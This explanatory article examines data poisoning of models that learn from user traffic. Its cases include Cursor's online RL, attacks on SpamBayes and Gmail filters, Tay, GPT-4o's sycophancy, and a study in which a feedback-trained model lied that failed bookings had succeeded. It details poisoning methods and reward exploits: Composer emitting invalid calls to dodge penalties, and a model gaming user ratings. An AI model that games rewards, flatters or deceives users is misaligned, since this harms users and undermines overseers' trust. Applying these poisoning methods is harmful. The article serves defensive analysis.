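# Poisoning attacks on models that train on their own deployment traffic

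## How a deployed model learns from its users, and who can interfere

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers adjust them only before release, so nothing a user types changes the model until the company ships a new version some months later. Some developers keep training the model while it is in service, using deployment traffic, which consists of the messages, ratings and other behaviour of the people and programs that use it. This traffic is plentiful and shows how real users react to real answers, but training on it lets anyone who can use the model add to its training data. Attackers can abuse this access through poisoning, which means supplying training data chosen to change what a model learns.

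The maker of Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, has published one of the fuller accounts of such training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company trained Composer, its model for writing and editing code, on the reactions of the programmers using it. Daily Dose of Data Science, a publisher of online courses, dates the account to March 2026. "RL" is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, a rule gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. The company had already used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key.

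### The loop, stage by stage

Each cycle begins when Cursor deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights of its model, Composer. Composer is an agent that reads files, runs terminal commands and edits the code in a user's project. The editor records what the user does next, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. Each cycle gathers billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from these interactions, and Cursor's servers convert them into rewards.

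Cursor has not published the full reward rule for Composer. For Tab, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified one. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it has an expected reward of

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above one quarter. A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise stays quiet. The rule Cursor really used also takes account of the length of the suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

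Next comes the update. Tab's training uses the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$ so that average reward rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right].$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the user's code and request), $a$ is what the model did, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the model gave to doing it, and $R$ is the reward. Actions with positive reward become more probable, and actions with negative reward become less probable. The formula holds only if the actions came from the weights now in training. After one update the old data is slightly stale, and collecting fresh data requires deploying the new weights to users. The update cycles were therefore short, between one and a half and two hours for Tab and about five hours for Composer.

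Before releasing an updated Composer, Cursor runs it through evaluations including CursorBench, its own benchmark of software engineering tasks. If the scores haven't dropped significantly, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts the cycle again, which it can do several times a day.

To measure the gain, Cursor ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new model and others the old one. With the newly trained Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error bars, so it is hard to know how reliable the two smaller figures are. The effect on Tab was larger. Its new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

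It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published with the model's release in May 2026, credits the improvement to simulated tasks and written hints and leaves out real-time RL. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes a less direct route, in which users give thumbs up or down and write comments, Cursor classifies the weaknesses they complain about, and the results shape the tests and tasks for later training. Cursor was renamed Grok Build at the end of November 2026 (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

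Other companies have described similar loops that run daily. *AIGQ* (2026) describes daily reinforcement learning for a language model that suggests search queries on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. Clicks are the reward, and the paper reports that the daily updates raised the click-through rate in a ten-day A/B test. *InitGen* (2026) covers an assistant that suggests ways to start a conversation before the user asks for anything. Its developers update it every day on new interactions. GitHub works more slowly. It trains dozens of candidate models a month for its coding assistant, Copilot, and tests each one offline, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, then in A/B tests.

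### Gaps in the reward, found without an attacker

Twice during Composer's training the model came to exploit the reward rule, with no hostile user involved.

The earlier case involved tool calls, the structured commands Composer uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor's pipeline at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. On a task Composer was likely to fail, a proper attempt would probably receive a negative reward, while an invalid call removed the example from the data and so avoided the penalty. Policy-gradient training could make invalid calls more common because it lowers the probability of penalised actions, and since probabilities must add up to one, the actions that escape the penalty become more probable. Composer began to emit invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as negative.

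The other exploit was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Training therefore pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask some of these questions, since requests are often ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function pushed it back towards editing. The rate of edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function to keep the rate steady. Jackson and colleagues do not describe the change in detail.

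The company reports no poisoning attack on Composer, but it would be unlikely to report one in an account of a product improvement, so the omission is little evidence either way. The two exploits show that training will find a gap in a reward rule if there is one, even in something as ordinary as a filter for malformed data. An outsider may not be able to influence training as strongly, because an attacker's feedback would appear in only some of the examples in a batch, while the model's own behaviour appears in all of them.

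Jackson and colleagues argue that live training also makes exploits harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users want their work done and react badly to cheating, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. This argument is reasonable for honest users, but a poisoner deliberately approves of the wrong behaviour, so feedback from that part of the traffic reinforces the behaviour instead of correcting it.

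### What a user can write, and what stays out of reach

In the gradient formula, the update depends on the situation, the action and the reward. The source of the training signal determines how many of these an ordinary user controls.

Some systems learn from the input text itself. In test-time training, a system updates its weights on the inputs it is processing, for example by predicting masked parts of them. The user writes the entire training example but can't choose the training task or how long the update lasts. If the operator discards the update after each request, a hostile user spoils only their own answer. Other people are at risk when the update persists or when their inputs share a batch with the attacker's.

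A second group of systems learns from pseudo-labels, which are the model's own answers, treated as correct in training although nobody has checked them. One version, the majority-vote reward, samples several answers to a question and rewards each one that matches the most frequent answer. Users write the questions, but the reward depends only on the model's answers, so users cannot mark an answer as correct. They can still choose questions that the model tends to get wrong, or word them to draw it towards a particular answer, and training will then reinforce the error.

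Composer and Tab are among the systems that learn from users' ratings or behaviour. A Composer user supplies the request, the surrounding code and the reaction, such as keeping the edit, deleting it or sending an annoyed reply, but the model writes the answer. An attacker can therefore only approve or disapprove of what the model actually does, and often only of what reaches the screen. In the system that *InitGen* describes, for instance, users can click only on suggestions that have survived filtering and ranking. Attackers can weaken this limit because they also write the prompt, and can ask for the behaviour they want to reward. Researchers have taught models false facts in this way, using only prompts and ratings.

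Users have more influence over training when a system learns more from each reaction. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes a method that learns from the user's next message instead of a click. It compares the model's response with what the model would have done had it seen that message beforehand, and trains the model towards the hindsight version. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, this improved scores on standard tests of instruction-following. The method would also learn from a dishonest user's complaints, which can convey much more detail than a click.

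Users can also interfere with how their reactions are reported. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of the Tab loop with a modified editor plug-in. The plug-in reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without a Tab press. (In the experiment itself, a language model scored the suggestions because the team didn't have enough real users.) Because a plug-in runs on the user's computer, the user can alter it. Unless the operator checks its reports against something else, a recorded acceptance may not reflect any programmer's judgement.

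Ordinary users cannot read or edit the weights, the reward code, the filters or other people's data. They can open several accounts, run programs that imitate users, recruit friends, and study each new checkpoint before trying again, which is convenient with a five-hour cycle. Some attackers don't need an account, because a coding agent reads files that strangers wrote, and if the operator trains on the session, that text goes into the training data.

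### How to measure an attack

An attack's size can be measured by its poison share, the fraction of training examples that are the attacker's, or by its poison count, the number of those examples. The same attack can look very different under the two measures. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or at least 25 million in a cycle of an hour and a half, so 1,000 poisoned requests in one cycle would be a poison share of at most 0.004%.

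The effect of such a small share depends largely on how the thousand are spread across different kinds of examples. Under the simplified Tab reward, a rare suggestion that honest programmers accept 20% of the time has an expected reward of −0.05, so training suppresses it. If an attacker who always accepts accounts for a fraction $q$ of its appearances, the acceptance rate becomes $0.2 + 0.8q$. This passes one quarter, where the expected reward turns positive, once $q$ exceeds 0.0625, or one appearance in sixteen. For a suggestion that appears 1,600 times in a cycle, that takes slightly more than a hundred false acceptances. This is arithmetic on a toy rule, not a measurement of Tab. A real model also generalises from similar suggestions, where honest reactions counteract the attack, and one cycle changes the weights only a little. Still, what matters may be the attacker's share of examples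 of one kind, which can be far higher than their share of all traffic.

The attack success rate measures a poisoning attack's effect as the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. It means little without the same model's rate before poisoning, since even unpoisoned models produce some false statements and insecure code.

Some poisoning attacks degrade a model, so that a spam filter starts blocking ordinary mail, for example, or a coding assistant gets worse at everything. Others steer it towards a particular output, such as a false claim about one company, and leave the rest of its behaviour alone. Operators tend to notice degradation in the tests they run before release, but they may miss steering because they have to think to test for the affected output. A backdoor is the hardest to spot because the model learns behaviour that appears only when a chosen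 trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the prompt, and it can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger.

Poisoning changes a model's weights, so its effect outlasts the conversation and reaches people who had no part in it. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, which also arrive as text and are easy to confuse with poisoning, leave the weights unchanged. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks its own rules. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page. In both cases, the model behaves as before once the text is removed, and other users are affected only if they load the same text.

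A jailbreak can poison a model if the operator trains on the conversation and rewards the jailbroken response. Training on attacks can also make a model follow its rules more often. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a chat service that keeps training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the main model stays fixed. They had a second model send it messages designed to make it break the rules in its instructions. Without this training, the attacks cut the model's compliance with those rules from 54.3% to 27.2%. The attacker did not set the reward, which came from a separate program that checked whether each response followed the rules. After training on the hostile conversations, the best version complied 61.2% of the time on scenarios it had not yet seen, and 75.2% of the time across all scenarios by the end of training.

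## Spam filters: the SpamBayes experiments and the attacks on Gmail

Spam filters are among the oldest widely deployed models that train on their own traffic. Spammers keep changing their wording, so a filter has to keep learning, and the fresh examples that are easiest to collect are the mail that users receive and the corrections they make. Yahoo! Mail was using such corrections by early 2004, when it had tens of millions of users. Libbey (2004), in *Yahoo! SpamGuard*, listed users' "This is spam" reports among the service's data sources, and noted that spammers could use free accounts to test their messages and then discard the accounts.

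### How SpamBayes scores a message

The most detailed published attacks on spam filters are those on SpamBayes, a free, open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. It sorts mail into spam, "ham" (legitimate mail) and "unsure". According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, the filter splits each message into words and other small pieces, such as parts of the header, and learns from known ham and spam.

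For each word $w$, let $a$ be the fraction of training spam that contains it and $b$ the fraction of training ham. The raw score is

$$p(w) = \frac{a}{a+b},$$

which runs from 0 for a word seen only in ham to 1 for a word seen only in spam. A word that has appeared in a single message would get one of these extremes on almost no evidence, so the filter pulls the score towards 0.5. If $n$ training messages contain the word, its final score is

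$$f(w) = \frac{0.45 \times 0.5 + n\,p(w)}{0.45 + n}.$$

The constants 0.45 and 0.5 are the default settings, according to one of the developers, Peters (2003), in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?*

Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "gasket" appears in ten of the ham and none of the spam. Its score is 0.225/10.45, or about 0.02, which is strong evidence of ham. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing "gasket", and the user correctly marks them all as spam. The word now appears in about 2% of the spam and 0.2% of the ham, so its score rises to 0.91. If the attack messages also contain a common word that was already in 2,000 of the ham and 1,000 of the spam, that word's score rises only from 0.33 to 0.35.

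Unbalanced training data makes the scores even more sensitive. In an example from Peters, a user trained the filter on 30,000 ham messages and only 100 spam, and a word that appears in 100 of the ham and none of the spam scores 0.002. If one of the spam messages had contained the word, the score would be 0.749.

To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6, and pools the rest with Fisher's method, a statistical test for combining independent pieces of evidence:

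$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}, \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2m}\!\left(-2\sum_{w} \ln f(w)\right).$$

Here $m$ is the number of words used, and $\chi^2_{2m}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. $S$ is the same expression as $H$ with $1-f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. When the word scores are all close to 1, $H$ is close to 1 and $S$ is close to 0, so $I$ is close to 1. By default, a message is ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure in between. Only the more extreme word scores enter the sum, so an attacker who shifts the scores of a few dozen rare words can change the verdict on a message made up mostly of common words.

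### Early doubts

In 2006 it was still unclear whether anyone could exploit this in practice. John Graham-Cumming of POPFile, another statistical filter, reviewed the evidence in the trade journal Virus Bulletin. He noticed that people's opinions tended to match the kind of filter they had. Two companies selling non-statistical filters said poisoning worked, while people with their own statistical filters said it did not. Paul Graham, whose work had popularised statistical filtering, argued in 2002 that a spammer would need words unusually common in the victim's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names, and that these differ for every recipient.

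Much of the evidence reviewed in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) was about evasion, in which a spammer adds innocent words to a message to get it past the existing filter. Graham-Cumming also ran a new experiment that changed what the filter learned. He had a filter sort 10,075 of his own emails and retrain on each one, using its own verdict as a pseudo-label. He mixed in junk messages, each with a real spam header and a body of one random eight-letter word. The filter always classified these as spam, and each one it learned from increased the total amount of spam, which lowered the fraction containing any given real spam word.

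The attack took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly more accurate on legitimate mail. An operator could defeat the attack by deleting rarely seen words or by not training on every message. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and called for more research.

His review included one contrary result. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam used for training and testing a filter. Precision, the percentage of messages labelled spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. The added words made legitimate mail look like spam, which an attacker can do without knowing the names of a user's friends.

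### Flooding the training set with ordinary words

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed this idea into an attack that needed far fewer messages. They assumed an organisation that retrains SpamBayes periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write the body of an email but not choose its headers, and the victim always labels the attacker's mail as spam when training. These labels are correct, so careful labelling by hand does not stop the attack.

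The "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes fills each message with a long list of ordinary words. A user whose legitimate mail keeps disappearing will either switch the filter off or search the spam folder for it, and either way will see the spammer's advertisements. The list can be as long as the attacker likes because adding one word does not change another's spam score, and raising a word's score generally raises the score of any message containing it. The most damaging message would therefore contain every possible word. Nobody could send such a message, but the researchers simulated it as an upper limit on the attack's effect.

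The SpamBayes experiments used test inboxes drawn from the TREC 2005 corpus, a public collection of 92,189 emails (52,790 spam and 39,399 legitimate) based on mail from the energy company Enron. The main experiments used 10,000 training messages, half of them spam, and others used 2,000. The poison share ranged from 0.1% to 10%. Each result is an average over ten runs, with a different tenth of the mail held back for testing each time.

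*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) later reported fuller results for a poison share of 1%, or 101 attack emails. The attack simulated as an upper limit caused SpamBayes to label 96% of ham as spam or unsure. The figure was 37% for the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and 19% for the top 25,000. An English dictionary of 98,568 words did no better than the shorter Usenet list, at 18%, because it lacks the slang and misspellings that people use in email.

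Nelson and colleagues describe a filter in this state as unusable. This is a judgement about users, since more than four-fifths of ham still arrived normally under the dictionary-word attack. It is reasonable because anyone who loses even one legitimate message in ten has to read through the spam folder, which the filter was supposed to make unnecessary.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, because every attack email contained the whole word list. At a 2% share, the English-dictionary emails held seven times as many words as all the original mail, or seven-eighths of the words in the training data. A limit on message length could be a simple defense, since fewer than 1% of the ham messages in the corpus exceed 5,000 words. Nelson objects that the corpus has lost many of its attachments, so real mail may be longer, and that an attacker can split the list over several messages.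 Splitting would require many more emails, though, because the dictionary would fill about twenty messages of 5,000 words. At that rate, 101 copies would take around 2,000 emails, or roughly 17% of the enlarged training set.

BogoFilter, the Thunderbird mail program and the learning part of SpamAssassin use the same learning algorithm, as *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) notes. How badly the attack would hurt them depends on what else each filter uses to classify mail. SpamAssassin, for example, also applies hand-written rules.

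### Blocking one expected message

Nelson and colleagues also tested a "focused attack", which tries to block one particular message and leave other mail alone. In their example, a company bidding for a contract sends the customer spam containing the names of its competitors and their products and employees, so that the filter later hides the competing bids. The attack emails can be of ordinary length and need to contain only some of the words in the target message.

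In the 2008 experiments, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words and sent 300 emails to a 5,000-message inbox changed the label of 60% of targets. An attacker who guessed half the words but sent only 100 emails changed the label of 32%. Nelson later repeated the tests with longer target messages and a fixed fraction of known words, which he considered more accurate. With half the words known, 101 attack emails in a 10,000-message inbox changed the label of more than 90% of targets.

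The filter labeled many of those target messages "unsure" rather than "spam". Some mail programs leave unsure messages in the inbox, where the victim would still see a competing bid. The headline success rates therefore overstate what an attacker with partial knowledge can achieve against users of those programs.

Nelson also dropped the assumption that users always mark the attacker's mail as spam. In this version, the attacker sends harmless text, such as newspaper articles, under headers like those of a planned spam campaign. Some users will leave it in the inbox, and the filter then learns to associate those headers with legitimate mail. SpamBayes failed to label about 10% of the campaign's messages as spam before the attack, and more than 80% when the attacker controlled about 1% of the training set. It handled spam from other senders as well as before. It is less certain that an attacker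 could carry out this attack, because users would have to accept unsolicited articles as legitimate mail.

### Two defences and where they failed

The more successful defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests every new message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares their accuracy on a quiz set of messages with known labels. If adding the message lowers accuracy too much, the defence excludes it from the training data.

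The 2008 trial was small, with training sets of 20 messages and quiz sets of 50, but the defence caught every dictionary-attack email and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) reported a larger trial in *The security of machine learning*. They set the threshold at three standard deviations below the median effect of ordinary messages, and every dictionary-attack email fell more than five below. In an inbox of about 1,000 messages, 1% of them poisoned, the attack with the Usenet list reduced the share of ham labelled correctly to 47%, and the defence restored it to 95%.

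The defence also wrongly rejected about 3% of honest mail. When there was no attack, it lowered accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 95% but raised accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long in the unoptimised version. Barreno and colleagues also point out that a new kind of spam may resemble legitimate mail more than old spam, so the defence could reject the examples most useful for training the filter.

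The defence mostly failed against the focused attack, because an email aimed at one future message does little harm to the quiz set, which contains other messages. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the defence rejected only 25% of the attack emails. The table gives Barreno and colleagues' results for targets in 1,000-message inboxes, again with a 1% poison share. SpamBayes classified the remaining targets as unsure.

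| Target's words known to attacker | Labelled ham, no defence | Labelled ham, with defence | Labelled spam, no defence | Labelled spam, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% | 0% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% | 23% | 20% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% | 79% | 62% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% | 86% | 66% |

The other defence adjusted the filter's thresholds instead of its training data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even when the scores are misleading. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half of the data, scored the other half, and set new thresholds where they best separated the two kinds of mail. SpamBayes then never labelled ham as spam, and it labelled only a moderate amount of ham unsure. But it also labelled almost all the spam unsure, even when poison made up only 1% of the training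 data, so users would have had to sort the spam themselves.

### From laboratory attacks to false votes

These experiments answered the objection that poisoning needs hundreds of thousands of messages or knowledge of the victim's friends, but they did not show that spammers were poisoning filters. Nelson reproduces four messages from 2006 to 2010, some of them strings of rare words that advertised nothing, and suspects that they were attacks on his colleagues' filter. He adds that nobody had seen such messages in the numbers needed to poison a large commercial filter such as Gmail's.

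Better evidence of real attacks comes from webmail. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes bots that controlled large numbers of compromised accounts and used them to vote that spam was "not spam", so that a spammer's machines could keep sending for longer before the provider blocked them. The researchers studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. They reported that existing detection mechanisms could not catch the attack, so they developed a method that clusters accounts to find the compromised ones.

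Voting on whether messages are spam gives an attacker more control than the SpamBayes experiments assumed. In those experiments, the attacker wrote the message and the victim labeled it honestly. A spammer with webmail accounts can send a message from elsewhere and use the accounts to label it, and so controls both the content and the label of the training example.

Google has reported the same tactic against Gmail. In the survey *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly try to skew the filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. Spammers made at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

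Bursztein does not disclose how many accounts or reports the four attempts involved, how far they moved the filter, whether more spam reached users, or what stopped them, so readers cannot calculate a poison share or an attack success rate. The account is good evidence that organised groups thought the attack worth repeating, but it gives little evidence about whether the attack worked. Google noticed these attempts because they were large, and a slower campaign might have gone unnoticed.

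### What Google recommends

Bursztein recommends three countermeasures, without saying how far Gmail itself relies on each.

An operator should limit how much of the training data a small group of users or internet addresses can supply, either by capping the number of examples per user or by giving each further report from the same user less weight. If a training run used a million reports and accepted at most ten from each account, an attacker would need 1,000 accounts to supply 1% of them. That makes the attack more expensive, but compromised accounts are for sale. Bursztein says that limits on what each account can do are a major reason for the black market in accounts and internet addresses. The operator should also avoid giving too much weight to users' reports of the filter's mistakes.

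He next recommends comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. In a "dark launch", the new classifier processes live traffic but its decisions do not take effect, so engineers can see how often it disagrees with the old one. They can also try the new classifier on a fraction of users or on old traffic. A campaign that makes the filter accept large amounts of spam should produce a jump in disagreement. However, retraining on legitimate data also changes a classifier, so someone has to decide how much change is suspicious.

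The remaining countermeasure is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must label accurately before launch. Poisoners can't alter it through their reports, and it catches slow damage that a comparison with last week's classifier might miss. Like the quiz set in the SpamBayes defence, it will miss an attack on one company's bids unless it includes messages like those bids.

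Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system and other signals. Bursztein presents this as protection against evasion, but it should also limit poisoning, since an attacker who poisons one component still has to get past the others.

### Turning reports against legitimate content

Attackers can also use reporting buttons to do harm in the opposite direction, which Bursztein calls "feedback weaponization". In his most prominent example, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores. He also shows a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor. Bursztein does not say that any model trained on the CNN ratings, but a classifier that learned from them would have been vulnerable to the same abuse.

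He advises against letting complaints trigger punishment directly. An operator should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and combine it with other signals. The operator also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake approval paid for it, because attackers have bought fake likes for innocent people's content, sometimes to hide their own and sometimes to get those people penalised.

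Microsoft has described a similar attack on its antivirus service and, unlike Google, disclosed some of the damage. On 7 March 2013 the service identified three legitimate programs as malware, including an installer for a Brother printer. The errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers, and Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. Jia and Batchelder explain in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had poisoned the company's automated systems a day earlier.

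By October of that year, Microsoft was receiving thousands of crafted files and suspicious usage reports a month, according to *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013). Attackers used some to probe the automation for weak points and others to poison its data. It is unclear how much of this system was a trained model rather than fixed rules, so the case is only partly comparable to Gmail's.

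In a later attack, in December 2013, a single crafted file raised the impact of incorrect detections from about one in a million in a normal month to one in 100,000, according to a Microsoft post republished by Secure Hunter (2014). Several other antivirus companies appeared to be targets too. Batchelder and Jia warned that attackers were also exploiting the exchange of samples between antivirus companies.

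## Chatbots changed by their users: Tay and GPT-4o

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting a deployed model, although it is unclear how much Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, and designed it to write like a 19-year-old girl. In about 16 hours Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which denied the Holocaust or abused people by name. Microsoft began deleting the offensive tweets and then suspended the account.

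Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote in an apology on 25 March that the company had filtered and stress-tested Tay before launch, but that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee admitted a "critical oversight" but, as PCWorld noted, did not explain how the attack worked. On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay tweeted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating one sentence several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took it down again and replaced it that December with another chatbot, Zo.

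### Repeating and learning

Many of the offensive tweets required no learning. Walker (2016) reported that Tay would post whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me", and people soon used this to make it say offensive things. Microsoft has not said whether its engineers built this feature or Tay learned it. Either way, a request to repeat something affects only the reply, so it resembles a jailbreak more than poisoning.

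Other offensive tweets were not repetitions. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "It was made up" and added a clapping emoji. Tay might have learned this from users earlier in the day. But New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* notes that Microsoft had built Tay on anonymised public data and material by comedians. The answer could also have come from that material, or from an unlucky combination of words. Comparing it with Tay's answer to the same question at launch would help to identify the source, but Microsoft published no such comparison.

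Microsoft advertised Tay as a chatbot that learned, promising on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets ..." (quoted in Snopes, 2016). That sounds more like a memory of each user than a change to the model everyone shares. In its first statement after the trouble started, Microsoft said that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot* (2016) objected to the word "learning" and described Tay as a system designed to work users' text into its responses.

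A program can repeat what users tell it by storing their phrases and reusing them, without changing any weights. Other users might not notice whether the program stored the phrases or changed its weights, because a stranger's words could reach them either way. The difference matters to the operator, who can delete stored phrases one by one but usually has to restore an earlier checkpoint to undo a change in the weights.

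Tay's tweets are also a poor record of what it learned, because some of them were probably not its own. It gave safe, canned answers on certain subjects, such as the killing of Eric Garner by New York police. Reporters suspected that Microsoft's staff were editing its output after it posted several nearly identical tweets condemning Gamergate, an online harassment campaign.

Tay is good evidence that hostile users will organise against a public chatbot within hours, but weak evidence of training-data poisoning. Later accounts, such as *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016), describe Tay as having learned from Twitter users, but Microsoft never said how much of the behaviour, if any, came from changed weights. It also didn't give the number of attackers or the share of the 96,000 tweets that were offensive, so the poison share and attack success rate cannot be calculated. Microsoft's shutdown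 of Tay is the only thing known to have stopped the attack.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI has disclosed much more about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. This time the training did use people's ratings, and there was no attacker. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

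OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it fine-tuned the model on examples of ideal responses and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined several signals, such as whether a response was correct, safe and helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

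A new signal can do this even if every rating is honest. Suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the older signals and 0.6 with users, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If the users' ratings have weight $w$ and the older signals have weight $1-w$, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

$$0.8(1-w) + 0.9w > 1.0(1-w) + 0.6w,$$

which is true when $w$ is above 0.4. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its weights. They show how a modest change in weighting can reverse which answer training favours.

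It is unclear how much of the change the ratings caused. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the ratings. It wrote that users' feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed more of the change to ratings, saying that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

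### How the update passed its tests

Before its release, the updated model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety evaluations focused on direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems.

The A/B tests, which involved a small number of users, also looked good. One of their measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which makes the result less reassuring. OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ratings and then took good ratings as evidence that the training had worked. The same problem would arise after a poisoning attack if the attacker's accounts were in the A/B test.

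The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch. They said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the numbers over the testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was simple partly because OpenAI had made one large update and knew the version before it was acceptable. A company that updates its model every few hours might first have to identify the last good checkpoint.

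OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let testers' doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good. The episode shows that a widely used model can change for the worse and still pass its release tests. It doesn't show that a small group could have caused the same change, since the ratings came from ordinary users and may have mostly pushed in the same direction. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), which tests deliberate poisoning through ratings, cites the episode as an example of the risks of learning from users.

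### Simulated users who are easy to influence

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training on user ratings can lead a model to manipulate and deceive users, which is worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already had safety training. A second language model played the users and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the Llama model on both by preference tuning, and repeated the process with the updated model.

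They tested four kinds of conversation. In the therapy setting, users described problems such as gambling or drinking and wanted encouragement to carry on. In the booking setting, the model tried to buy a ticket with a tool that always failed, which the user couldn't see. In the advice setting, users were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. In the political setting, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

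At first every user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful answer could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging addictions, agreeing with extreme political views and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. Some of these results depend on artificial conditions, such as a booking tool that never works, so the experiments show that the behaviour can arise but give little evidence of how often it would.

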